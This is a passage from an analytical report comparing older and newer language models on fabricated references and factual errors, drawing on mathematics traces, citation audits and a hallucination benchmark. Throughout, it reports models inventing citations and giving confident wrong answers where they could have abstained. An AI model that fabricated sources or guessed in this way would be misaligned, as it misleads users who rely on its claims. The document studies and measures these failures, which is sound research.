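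The prediction is crude because it combines lengths from two models with citing rates averaged over all eight, and one of the two wasn't among the eight. The matched problems were also unusually short for ResearchMath-14K, where the rewritten statements average 1,192 characters. Still, these approximations would have to be badly wrong for length to explain the whole rise.

### No known answer

Leipzig Tier-4 and Soohak contain only questions with known answers. In ResearchMath-14K, the AI agent that rewrote the problems labelled 59% of them open, 18% of unknown status, 15% partially solved and 8% solved. If models cited mainly because a problem had no known answer, the citation rate should be much higher on ResearchMath-14K than on the other two. It is highest there, but by less than three points, a gap that could easily be due to chance with about 90 questions in each set.

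Whether a problem is open may still affect how much a model cites once it starts. Son and colleagues read 100 traces that GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-30B had written on ResearchMath-14K problems. In 21 of them, the model listed related literature and gave "open" as its answer. Such a trace might name a dozen papers, but it adds no more to the citing rate than a trace that uses the word "paper" once. Traces on open problems could therefore contain many more references than traces on solved ones without changing the citing rate.

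Getting stuck doesn't seem to make models cite more either. Phrases such as "dead end" and "cannot solve" appeared in 19.6% of traces on HLE-Verified and 17.4% on ResearchMath-14K, although models cited more on ResearchMath-14K. HLE is also hard enough to leave models stuck. A later version of Qwen3-30B answered 14.0% of a set of 315 HLE questions correctly, compared with 71.9% on AIME.

### Specialised knowledge and academic wording

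This leaves specialised knowledge and academic wording as the more likely explanations, but comparing the five sets can't separate their effects because all three research-level sets presumably have both. Models also cite at a high rate on the human-written sets, so rewriting by an AI isn't needed for that. But mathematicians also write in an academic style, so the wording could still be the cause.

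The rewritten problems contain no formal citations, but many still refer to earlier work. One, about the boundaries of certain fractal regions, mentions "a theorem of Brjuno-Yoccoz". Another, about rotating shapes inside larger shapes, includes what "is known" for line segments and balls. In a paper, sentences like these usually come with a reference. AIME problems have no such sentences, since their answers are whole numbers and they require only school mathematics.

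HLE-Verified is the most informative set here because experts wrote its questions to test specialised knowledge but worded them as exam questions. Models cite much less often when answering them, which is mild evidence that wording affects citing. However, the questions probably also require less obscure knowledge than those in the research-level sets, which could explain some of the difference.

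### What the keyword counter picks up

The citing rate is based on a list of 20 words and phrases, including "article", "survey", "journal", "arxiv", "doi" and "art of problem solving". Son and colleagues say they convert the trace to lower case and count exact substrings. If so, "doi", the abbreviation for a paper's permanent identifier, would match "doing", "article" would match "particle", and "book" would match "bookkeeping". Whole words can also match where nothing is cited, since an "open book" is a structure in topology and a geometry problem may involve folding a sheet of paper.

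If the counter matched "doing", a 10% rate on AIME would be surprisingly low for responses of 6,000 or 7,000 tokens. The code may match only whole words, or models may seldom write "doing" when they solve competition problems. The counting code would settle this, but Son and colleagues mention releasing only problems and traces.

The AIME result limits how many of the matches on ResearchMath-14K could be accidental. Even if every match on AIME were accidental, matches at the same rate would produce a citing rate of only 27% to 38% on ResearchMath-14K, by the length calculation above. However, accidental matches could be more common in research mathematics, because terms such as "particle" and "open book" appear there much more often than in school competitions.

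The word search also misses many references. On ResearchMath-14K, the block-by-block reading found references in 147 more traces than the word search did, so at least that many named a source without using any word on the list. The invented Winkelmann citation contains none of the 20 entries. A model raises its citing rate by writing "a paper by Winkelmann" but not by writing "Winkelmann's result", even if it is relying on the same source.

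Part of the gap between generations could therefore come from a change in phrasing. On ResearchMath-14K, the separate count of reference mentions also rose in every pair, so phrasing can't explain the whole gap. The other four sets have no such count.

The other four sets also lack checks for fake references, which is a larger gap in the evidence. The eight models produced 3,568 traces across the five sets, but the search agent verified references only in the 720 from ResearchMath-14K. The results therefore don't show whether the share of references that are fake rises with difficulty, or whether the few references on AIME are more reliable. Running the same agent on the remaining 2,848 traces would answer both questions without generating new responses.

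### Studies that change the task

Other researchers have kept the model fixed and varied what they asked it to write. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) studied GPT-4o, a 2024 model that OpenAI has since replaced several times. They asked it for six literature reviews with at least 20 citations each, covering three mental disorders that differ in how much research exists on them. For each disorder, one review was a general overview and the other dealt with digital treatments.

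The share of fake references was 6% for major depression (4 of 68), 28% for binge eating disorder (17 of 60) and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder (14 of 48). This fits the idea that models invent more references on subjects with less literature in their training data. But a narrower topic didn't always raise the share. For binge eating disorder, it was 46% in the specialised review and 17% in the general one, while for body dysmorphic disorder it was 24% in the specialised review and 32% in the general one. With only one review of each kind, a single bad run could account for differences like these.

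In this experiment, GPT-4o also gave fewer references in the specialised reviews (74) than in the general ones (102). The number of fake references was almost the same, with 18 in the specialised reviews and 17 in the general ones.

In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026), Zhao, Tang and Qian gave four closed-book models the same 144 questions from six academic areas and changed only the instructions. The plain version asked for a paragraph with five citations. Another restricted the citations to recent years, typically a five-year range, and a third asked for a survey-style text with eight citations. They looked up every reference in two scholarly databases and classed it as existing, fabricated or unresolved. The table gives the fabricated share.

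| Model | Plain request | Recent years only | Survey style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 15.7% | 34.7% | 16.1% |
| GPT-4o | 28.1% | 45.1% | 30.2% |
| LLaMA 3.1-8B | 36.9% | 39.4% | 43.6% |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 44.2% | 45.5% | 54.7% |

These figures are probably too low, because 36% to 61% of references were unresolved, and 16 of the 35 unresolved references checked by hand were fabricated. Even so, the date limit clearly reduced the share of references confirmed to exist, from 38.1% to 11.9% for Claude Sonnet and from 23.5% to 1.9% for GPT-4o. The models still gave about five references per question, nearly all dated within the permitted range, but often the papers did not exist.

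The questions were no harder in the date-limited version, but models had to recall recent papers, which are likely to be rarer in their training text. Asking for more references does not always raise the share that are fake. In the survey version, that share barely changed for Claude Sonnet, while the share confirmed to exist rose to 47.5%. The fake share did rise for the two small open-weight models, which apparently knew fewer real papers.

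Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, found that instructions had a similar effect in 36 academic-style documents from four systems, including Gemini 3 and ChatGPT 5.1. Documents written under stricter citation requirements had more invalid or inconsistent references. Without such requirements, the systems made unsupported claims more often than they invented citations. Davis and Mahmoud conclude that the errors depend on "task structure rather than simply topic difficulty". The evidence for this is thin, with an average of nine documents per system, but the date-limit experiment supports it.

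These studies mostly look at models that were asked for references, while the models in ResearchMath-14K were asked only for a solution. The studies can help explain why a reference is fake, but not why a model offers one unasked. Perhaps models treat a problem written in the style of a paper as an implicit request for citations. Nobody has yet tested this directly.

### An experiment to separate the four meanings

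ResearchMath-14K contains 1,171 problems labelled solved and 8,313 labelled open. An experimenter could give both models in a pair the same 90 problems from each group, matched by research field and, where possible, by source document. A mathematician should first recheck the labels, because an AI agent assigned them after consulting at most ten later papers.

The experimenter would then write each problem in two ways, once in the usual research style and once as an exam question with the same mathematics but no names of earlier authors or remarks about what is known. Half the prompts would include a page of relevant definitions and theorems, without authors or titles, to vary the need for specialised knowledge. To vary length, the experimenter would run each version at low and high reasoning effort. Some older models have no such setting, so the results should also include reference mentions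 per thousand words.

That makes eight versions of each problem and 2,880 traces for a pair. Son and colleagues found an average of 27.6 mentions per trace. At that rate, an agent would have nearly 80,000 mentions to check, so verifying a random sample from each version would be more practical.

The most useful result would be each change's effect on the gap between the older and newer model. If exam wording removes most of the gap, newer models are mainly responding to academic style. If supplying the theorems removes most of it, the newer model was probably citing papers to support steps it could not justify from the prompt alone. A smaller gap on solved problems would suggest that the lack of a known answer contributes to it. If the gap disappears when citations are counted per thousand words, that would suggest longer reasoning is the cause. If the gap stays about the same in every version,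 the cause is more likely to be how developers trained the newer models than the questions themselves.

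## What happens when models are asked for references

Citing references was optional on the open mathematics problems, but in most studies of invented references, models are asked for references, which are then checked. Many researchers also ask language models for references in their own work, and some invented ones end up in published papers. Yin (2026) estimated in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* that 146,932 hallucinated citations were added to scientific papers in 2025 alone.

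A request usually sets the number of references, at least roughly, so such studies bear mainly on the share claim.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

*Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023), the best-known early comparison, found a large improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. In April 2023, Walters and Wilder asked both models to write a short paper on each of 42 topics, citing at least five scholarly sources. They searched for every cited work in library databases and on the web, and if one seemed not to exist, they also looked through the journal issue where it should have been. They found that 55% of GPT-3.5's 222 references were fake, compared with 18% of GPT-4's 414.

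GPT-4 also cited more references per paper, 9.9 compared with 5.3, but the number of fakes per paper still fell from about 2.9 to 1.8. Among its references to real works, 24% contained a substantive error such as a wrong year, down from 43%.

Walters and Wilder avoided specialised science and chose topics like those of first-year student essays, such as the original purpose of Stonehenge and the effects of Brexit on the British economy. Even on these general topics, 70% of the 23 book chapters that GPT-4 cited did not exist.

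### Two pairs with opposite results

Three years later, *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) tested ten models from six developers, all without search. For each of about 100 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI, Naser used one prompt to ask for the most important papers and another to ask for significant advances from 2020 to 2025. Naser ran each prompt three times, asking the models for at least eight papers and telling them to cite only papers they were confident existed.

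Naser looked up the resulting 69,557 references in three scholarly databases, CrossRef, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, and gave the best match for each reference a score out of 100. The title counted for up to 60 points, the authors for 20 and the year for 20. A reference with the right authors and year but only half a match on the title would score 70. For the main results, Naser counted any reference scoring below 80 as hallucinated, but also reported rates for a looser threshold of 65.

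On the main measure, the ten models ranged from 11.4% to 56.8%. They included two pairs of older and newer models from the same developer. The newer model's percentage was higher than the older one's in one pair and lower in the other.

| Older → newer model | Hallucinated (score below 80) | Hallucinated (score below 65) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini → GPT-5-mini | 45.3% → 11.4% | 16.7% → 9.3% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 → Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.8% → 56.8% | 19.2% → 22.8% |

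The looser threshold shrinks the improvement in OpenAI's pair from 33.9 percentage points to 7.4, and the decline in Anthropic's from 8.0 points to 3.6.

It is also the better guide to whether a paper exists. Naser had a model with web search look up 75 references that scored between 65 and 79, and it found that 71 were real. References in that range make up 58% of those that count as hallucinated under the stricter threshold, and 63% for GPT-4o-mini. So most of the references GPT-4o-mini seemed to invent were probably real papers with garbled details, and much of the measured improvement is in getting those details right.

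Haiku 4.5 did somewhat worse than Haiku 3.5 by either threshold, but it also gave 12% fewer references. The number of references scoring below 65 rose only from 1,490 to 1,559. Naser offers several possible reasons for the higher share of low-scoring references, including changes to the training data and tuning for caution, but the audit cannot separate them.

Model size made a more consistent difference than age. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had a lower rate than the smaller Llama 4 Scout (33.5% compared with 49.4%), and GPT-5-mini had a lower rate than the smaller GPT-5-nano (11.4% compared with 23.3%).

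### Totals that do not add up

Naser also reports that 74.1% of references were hallucinated when the prompt asked for recent work and 55.0% when it asked for seminal work. The overall rate is about 42%, lower than both, which would be impossible if every reference came from one of those two requests.

The likely explanation is another task, which Naser describes in an appendix. Models picked the five most relevant papers from a list of candidates on a topic. Naser collected 15,150 responses, exactly the number ten models would produce if each answered 606 requests from memory, 606 picking tasks and 303 control prompts. With eight papers per request and five per picking task, each model would give 7,878 references, close to GPT-4o-mini's actual total of 7,824. If the totals do include about 3,000 papers per model copied from a list, a rate of 65% from memory would come out at about 40% overall.

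This matters most for GPT-5-mini, which gave only 3,555 references. If 3,030 of those were picks from a list, it supplied about 525 from memory, or less than one per request. Its low overall rate would be weak evidence of how well it recalls papers. The 331 references that scored below 65 could be mostly invented, which would make its recall worse than GPT-4o-mini's, or they could be mostly picks from the list that the databases failed to match.

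Naser suggests that OpenAI may have trained the GPT-5 models to cite only when confident. Incomplete responses could also explain the low total of references. Naser has released the data, so anyone could check this by recounting the references for each task. Until someone does, the fall from 45.3% to 11.4% is weak evidence that the newer model's memory for papers improved.

### Familiar fields, recent papers and the control prompt

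In Naser's audit, hallucination rates differed about as much between fields as between many of the models. The models hallucinated 26.6% of references in AI, 39.4% in biomedicine, 41.8% in climate science and 50.1% in structural engineering. Naser attributes the differences between fields to training text, since AI researchers post most of their papers openly while structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals.

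Every model did 12 to 24 points worse when asked for recent work. The direction of this result is more reliable than the two percentages behind it, because Zhao, Tang and Qian also found more fabrication when they restricted citations to recent years. The effect complicates comparisons between model generations, because a request for papers from 2020 to 2025 favours a newer model. Its training text probably covers more of that period, even if it is no better at recalling that text.

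As a control, Naser asked models to explain the same topics but told them not to cite specific papers, authors or references. None of the 3,030 responses contained a citation, and Naser concludes that models invent references because people ask for them. But the result shows that models follow an instruction not to cite, and it leaves open what they do when a prompt doesn't mention references. The ResearchMath-14K prompt didn't mention them, and in most traces the models named at least one outside source.

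### A finding that has mostly expired

Naser left out reasoning-specialised models and the largest systems, so the audit covers small and mid-sized models. A broader, more recent test gives a much better picture. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, published on 2 November 2026, Queen and Zou (2026) reran 50 widely cited findings about language models. They used 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026, including large and small, open and closed models.

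For each finding, they repeated the original set-up on the newer models and fitted a trend line to the size of the effect by release date. They then expressed the effect at the end of September 2026 as a fraction of the original. A value of 1 means the effect is as strong as when the paper came out, and 0 means it is gone. They call a finding expired if a fifth or less of the effect remains.

| Verdict | Findings | Share of the 50 |
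|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | 44% |
| Weakened | 17 | 34% |
| Persists | 8 | 16% |
| Strengthened | 3 | 6% |

Fabricated citations are among the 22 expired findings. Queen and Zou sent Walters and Wilder's prompts to recent models and found that GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invent references, though some other models still invent them. In *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a commentary on the work, Turner (2026) interprets the results as showing that the best current models invent references at a rate at or near zero.

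A finding can count as "expired" before the problem is solved. If Queen and Zou measured the effect as the share of references that were fake, the finding could expire with 11% still fake, a fifth of the original 55%. The verdict also depends on the trend across all the models, and Queen and Zou note that a finding can expire even if the effect remains strong in some of them. They also chose widely cited findings, and developers have probably worked hardest on well-known failures.

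Despite those reservations, this is the strongest evidence against the share claim for requested references, because it covers far more models than any comparison of two models and uses the same prompts that produced the 55% figure.

However, the prompts ask for student essays on broad subjects. Queen and Zou list "niche-domain hallucinations" separately and class that finding as weakened, not expired. Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, tested a narrow subject, neurocritical care (the intensive care of patients with brain injuries). In March 2026, they switched off search and asked three models for exactly ten references from 2020 or later on each of ten topics in the field, telling them not to fabricate anything.

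Each model gave 100 references, of which 27 from GPT-5.3, 50 from Grok-4 and 8 from DeepSeek-V3 did not exist. 69% of GPT-5.3's references were faulty when smaller errors, such as a wrong page number, are included. The difference from Queen and Zou's results could be due to the subject, the demand for recent papers or improvements in the models, since GPT-5.3 is older than GPT-6.1-Sol. Giving GPT-6.1-Sol the neurocritical care prompts would help to separate these explanations.

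Other published rates often come from models that are even older by the time anyone reads them. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) analyzed 1,845 publications that compare language models and found a median model age of 474 days at publication, or almost 16 months. Queen and Zou found that most of the claims they tested had faded or disappeared within 15 months of publication. Readers of a new paper that reports a high fabrication rate should check which model it tested before drawing any conclusion about current ones.

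### One model name, several rates

How researchers ask for references can change the result more than the model's generation does. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used an unusually strict request, requiring each of 13 models to supply 10, 20 or 30 references at a time in 40 areas of computer science. Xu and colleagues extracted 331,809 references and counted a reference as invalid if they could find no work with a closely matching title. They checked 400 of the invalid references by hand and found that 392 had been labelled correctly.

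About half of the references were invalid. The rate was 14.2% for DeepSeek V3.1, 21.8% for Claude Sonnet 4, 50.9% for GPT-5 and 94.9% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B. The 13 models came out within about nine months of one another, and each came from a different developer, so the study cannot show a trend. It does show that models released around the same time can differ far more than the models in either of Naser's two pairs.

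The rates also rose steadily with the reference's stated publication year, from 27.6% for 2000 to 98.8% for 2025. Combining web search with an instruction to reason step by step had no consistent effect.

Several of these studies include GPT-5 and closely related models. OpenAI said it had reduced fake citations in GPT-5 when it released the model in August 2025, according to Information for Practice's *Can researchers stop AI making up citations?* (2025), a summary of a *Nature* news story. The independent results range from 7% to 51%.

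| Study | Model | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-5 | 10, 20 or 30 computer science references at a time | 50.9% invalid |
| Seifi and Seyfi | GPT-5.3 | Ten recent references on a neurocritical care topic | 27% fabricated |
| Naser | GPT-5-mini | At least eight references on a topic, probably with picks from a list included | 9.3% or 11.4% hallucinated |

*Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, an orthopaedic study, based its prompts on clinical guidelines and found that 195 of 2,736 references (7.1%) were fabricated. An earlier study by McCavitt and colleagues had found 7.9% for ChatGPT-4o mini, but the prompts, guidelines and browsing conditions differed, so the small drop is not evidence of a trend. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, GPT-5 answered a postgraduate orthopaedic examination at expert level, yet a third of its references were fabricated or misrepresented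 a source. Faulty references appeared in correct and incorrect answers alike.

The trend from an older model to GPT-5 can appear to rise or fall depending on which of these GPT-5 numbers is used in the comparison. Only studies that give both generations the same task are useful for measuring the trend.

Pastucha, Skarżyński and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Accuracy in Large Language Model Chatbots*, tested the references that six chatbot set-ups gave in otorhinolaryngology (ear, nose and throat medicine): ChatGPT 4.0, ChatGPT 4.1, ChatGPT 4.1 with web search, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. On three consecutive days, they asked each set-up for papers on 25 well-cited guideline topics. They then checked all 1,947 references they received.

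ChatGPT 4.1 with search was the most accurate, with 51% of its references entirely correct, though some of these lacked an identifier. The share of references that were totally false ranged from 1% to 22% for ChatGPT and from 0% to 26% for Gemini, depending on the version and the day. Newer versions generally did better, but not consistently. The two set-ups with search beat the four without it, so part of the improvement from ChatGPT 4.0 to ChatGPT 4.1 with search comes from search rather than the newer model.

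The answers also changed a great deal from one day to the next, which makes small differences between versions hard to interpret. But repeating a question can help identify invented references, because models tend to give the same real papers again and invent different ones each time. In Naser's audit, references that a model gave only once in three runs matched a real paper 28.6% of the time, while those that appeared in at least two runs matched 88.9% of the time.

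### Two Qwen generations and a changing number of references

Whether a newer model gives more accurate references can depend on what counts as correct, as a comparison of two Qwen generations shows. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) asked nine models, without search, for 5, 10 or 15 references on each of 50 computer science topics. They checked the title, authors, year, venue and permanent identifier (DOI) separately. The table compares Qwen2.5-32B with the newer Qwen3-30B.

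| References requested | Correct title, Qwen2.5 → Qwen3 | Correct DOI, Qwen2.5 → Qwen3 | Everything correct, Qwen2.5 → Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.8% → 55.2% | 54.9% → 33.3% | 10.5% → 6.8% |
| 10 | 43.4% → 43.1% | 53.8% → 25.4% | 8.4% → 4.5% |
| 15 | 40.2% → 34.4% | 53.5% → 20.2% | 8.0% → 3.1% |

Qwen3, the newer model, gets every detail of a reference right less often than the older model, whether it is asked for five, ten or fifteen references. Checking only the title is closer to testing whether the paper exists, and on that measure Qwen3 is better at five references, level at ten and worse at fifteen.

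Qwen2.5-32B is also exceptionally good at DOIs. When asked for fifteen references, no other model in the study got more than 30% of the DOIs right. Qwen3-30B gives a higher share of fully correct references than the smaller Qwen2.5-14B at every list length, though at fifteen the difference is only 3.1% to 2.9%. The two larger models also differ in design, since Qwen2.5-32B uses all of its 32 billion parameters for every word fragment, while Qwen3-30B uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion. Comparing them therefore tests two designs as much as two generations, and it doesn't establish that newer Qwen models recall references less well.

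Chen and colleagues also found that versions of the Qwen models trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning were less accurate than the ordinary versions. When asked for fifteen references, the reasoning version of Qwen2.5-14B got 0.4% fully correct, compared with 2.9% for the ordinary version.

The effect of asking for more references is easier to interpret because the model stays the same. Qwen3 gave about 2.8 correct titles and 2.2 incorrect ones when asked for five references, and 5.2 correct and 9.8 incorrect when asked for fifteen. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy was highest for the first two references in a list and fell sharply after that. Models apparently start with the papers they can cite most reliably, so each additional reference is more likely to be wrong than the one before.

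### How this fits with the mathematics results

The best recent models seldom invent references in essays on broad subjects. But on open mathematics problems, the newer model in all four matched pairs averaged more fake references per response. Both results can be true because the studies differ in several ways.

The most important difference between the studies is whether they asked for references. Kimi K2 was tested both ways. Xu and colleagues required a fixed number of references from a September 2025 version, and 41.9% were invalid. Son and colleagues gave K2 mathematics problems without mentioning references, and it named only 1.9 sources per trace, of which 5.3% were fake. The studies covered different subjects and checked references differently, and Son and colleagues also counted vague mentions, which lowers their figure. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that a model mostly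 names sources it remembers well when it is free to cite nothing, and that a quota forces it to name ones it remembers less well.

K2.6, the newer model, named 60 sources per trace without a quota. On the mathematics problems, older and newer models differed most in how readily they cited sources, and a quota would have hidden that difference.

The studies also cover different subjects. Walters and Wilder's topics have large literatures that include famous papers, and models tend to cite famous papers. In Naser's audit, the real papers that models cited had a median of 359 to 1,133 citations, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for typical papers in those fields. Rao and colleagues describe an earlier study in which GPT-4o suggested 274,000 references for 10,000 papers. Only 40% to 50% of the suggested references existed, and about 90% of those were among the most-cited tenth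 of their field.

Linardon and colleagues found that GPT-4o invented a much larger share of its references for less studied mental disorders than for a well-studied one. Open problems in mathematics are even more obscure. A research-level question about the boundary of a particular fractal, for example, has few famous papers for a model to cite. A model could therefore recall more papers than its predecessor and still invent many of its references on such problems.

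How often a model invents references may also depend on its developer. The two models that Queen and Zou single out as rarely inventing references come from OpenAI and Anthropic, while all eight models in the mathematics study are open-weight models from Chinese companies. Naser found almost no difference between open and closed models as groups, with 41.3% and 42.3% of references hallucinated, but those models were smaller and the totals probably include references picked from a list. Giving DeepSeek R1 and V4-Pro the same 42 essay topics would be a direct check. If V4-Pro invented few references there, its behaviour in the mathematics study would be better explained by the subject and by not being asked for references than by a general weakness in DeepSeek's newer models.

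Search could account for some of the remaining contrast. The models couldn't use it on the mathematics problems, whereas many people use chatbots that can look papers up. In the otorhinolaryngology study, the versions with search did best, but about half of their references were still at least partly wrong. This result and the inconsistent effect that Xu and colleagues found suggest that search helps only if the model uses it to check what it cites.

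Finally, the essay and audit results are mostly shares of references that were fake, while the consistent rise on mathematics is in the number of fakes per trace. DeepSeek V4-Pro named 57.8 sources per trace, so its fake share would have to be below 0.9% for it to produce no more fakes than R1, which averaged 0.5 per trace. A fake share of 2% would be a great success by Queen and Zou's standard, but at V4-Pro's rate of citing, it would still mean more than twice as many fakes per trace as R1 produced.

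## Factual accuracy beyond references, from one generation to the next

A response that cites nothing can still give a wrong date, a wrong definition or a theorem that nobody has proved. The claim that newer models are less accurate overall covers these errors as well as wrong references.

### Two early results that supported the claim

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues made the best-known case that newer models give more wrong answers even as their scores rise, in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024). They compared earlier and later models from three families, OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and BigScience's BLOOM, on tasks that included addition, anagrams, geography and science questions. The later models got more answers right, but they also avoided far fewer questions, often giving plausible wrong answers where earlier models had avoided answering.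 Human checkers frequently missed the errors. The newest model in the comparison was a version of GPT-4, so the finding describes models from 2023 and before.

OpenAI reported a similar result in April 2025 in the system card for o3 and o4-mini, the document describing how it tested the models before release. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, o3 answered 59% correctly, compared with 47% for the older o1, but its hallucination rate rose from o1's 16% to 33%. The smaller o4-mini answered 36% correctly and had a hallucination rate of 48%. If these figures are all shares of the full question set, as they appear to be, o1 left about 37% of the questions unanswered and o3 only 8%. OpenAI attributed the results to o3 making more claims overall, both correct and incorrect.

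OpenAI's next generation of models, by contrast, made fewer factual errors. In September 2025, alongside the paper by Kalai and colleagues, the company published results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. The newer model would rank slightly lower by accuracy, although it gave about a third as many wrong answers. For the full-size models, according to the GPT-5 system card, the share of factual claims containing an error was 65% lower for GPT-5-thinking than for o3 on prompts typical of ChatGPT use, with web browsing on. OpenAI chose these tests, so independent results are stronger evidence.

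### How AA-Omniscience scores an answer

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently of their developers, built a benchmark that counts wrong answers and abstentions separately. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). An AI agent wrote the questions from authoritative publications and was meant to pick facts that only an expert in the field would know. For example, one question requires the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, which is 24.8.

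The models are closed-book, and their instructions say that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A grading model then marks each answer as correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) or not attempted (a). Jackson and colleagues calculate three scores from these counts:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

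The index runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns, and an abstention counts as zero.

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gave a wrong answer, rather than a partial answer or none, on the questions it failed to get right. Because it excludes correct answers, it does not measure how often the model's answers are wrong overall. A model that gets 99 of 100 questions right and guesses wrongly on the last one has a hallucination rate of 100%.

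A newer model can therefore give more right answers and fewer wrong ones but still have a higher hallucination rate, as in this invented example.

| Out of 100 questions | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40 | 70 |
| Incorrect | 30 | 24 |
| Not attempted | 30 | 6 |
| Hallucination rate | 30/60 = 50% | 24/30 = 80% |
| Wrong answers as a share of attempts | 30/70 = 43% | 24/94 = 26% |
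| Omniscience Index | 10 | 46 |

The newer model is better for someone whose questions resemble the test. But if someone asked 100 questions that neither model could answer, and the hallucination rates carried over, the older model would give 50 wrong answers and the newer one 80. Research-level questions are closer to this second case, so a rising hallucination rate matters more for them than for everyday questions, even when total errors on the benchmark have fallen.

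Only three of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested scored above zero on the index. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8, although it got only 36% of the questions right. Grok 4 and GPT-5 both got 39% right, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. These rates cover only the questions a model didn't get right, so GPT-5 was wrong on 81% of the remaining 61%, or about 49% of all questions. Jackson and colleagues point out that the index has a weakness at this level of difficulty. A model that refused every question would have scored zero and come fourth.

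They also compared the index with their company's Intelligence Index, an average of ten other benchmarks in areas such as science, coding and mathematics. Models with high general scores were not always reliable on facts. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on the Intelligence Index but guessed too often to do well on facts. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model that scores below the leading models on most general benchmarks, was more reliable than Kimi K2 Thinking and Grok 4 Fast. Among open-weight models, larger ones got more facts right but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates.

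That comparison would be harder to repeat today because the Intelligence Index now includes AA-Omniscience, so some agreement between the two scores is built in. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, AA-Omniscience has been part of the index since January 2026 and now makes up 15% of the total.

### Successive models from three developers

Jackson and colleagues compared different models at one point in time, so their finding doesn't show whether a developer's newer models are more reliable than its older ones. Later results on the same 6,000 questions allow that comparison. The index is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, so the missing figures can be calculated from the published ones.

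| Older → newer model | Correct | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 → GPT-5.5 | 39% → 57% | 49% → 37% | 81% → 86% | −10 → 20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro → Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% → at most 56% | 40% → at most 24% | 85% → at most 55% | 13 → 33 |
| Claude Fable 5 → Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.4% → 67.2% | 22.0% → 23.8% | 63.6% → 72.6% | 43 → 43 |

GPT-5.5's accuracy comes from Artificial Analysis and its index score from *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The model gave about a quarter fewer wrong answers than GPT-5, but its hallucination rate was slightly higher because it got many more questions right and still seldom abstained on the rest. The article fairly criticises GPT-5.5 for abstaining less often than its peers, but that doesn't mean it was less accurate than GPT-5.

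Google's pair improved differently. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 in November 2025, mainly because of its high accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 33 without getting many more questions right. Its accuracy was at most 56%, the figure for the third most accurate model, which ranked above it. Nearly all of its gain must therefore have come from giving fewer wrong answers.

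The Claude pair offers some support for the general claim. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 answered 1.8 percentage points more of the questions correctly than Fable 5. By the calculation above, it also answered 1.8 points more of them incorrectly, so its index score did not change. Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions. Claude Opus 5, an earlier release from the same company, had also become more likely to answer when uncertain, which raised its hallucination rate to 50%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*.

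Small changes in these figures call for caution because the same model can score differently on different dates. Fable 5's hallucination rate was 55% when it came out in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*. By September, Artificial Analysis listed it as 63.6%, possibly because the company had changed its grading model in August. This shift is almost as large as the nine-point rise from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, but that rise is more reliable because Artificial Analysis published both figures together, presumably with the same grader. GPT-5.5's five-point rise over GPT-5 is too small to rely on, since their scores were published months apart. The drop in GPT-5.5's wrong answers is more than twice as large.

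OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra scored 44 on the same version of the test, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page. Its accuracy was at most 65.4%, because it ranked below Fable 5 on that measure. It was therefore wrong on at most 22% of the questions, and its hallucination rate was at most about 63%, both well below GPT-5.5's figures.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1. Its 3,000 questions exclude the 600 that the company had made public and those that most models had come to answer correctly. Most models score lower on it, and the company says the two versions are not directly comparable. Claude Fable 5.2 leads *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a score of 67 and 79% of questions correct. That implies it answered about 12% wrong, half of Fable 5.1's share on the older and generally easier set. The change of questions is unlikely to explain an improvement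 that large.

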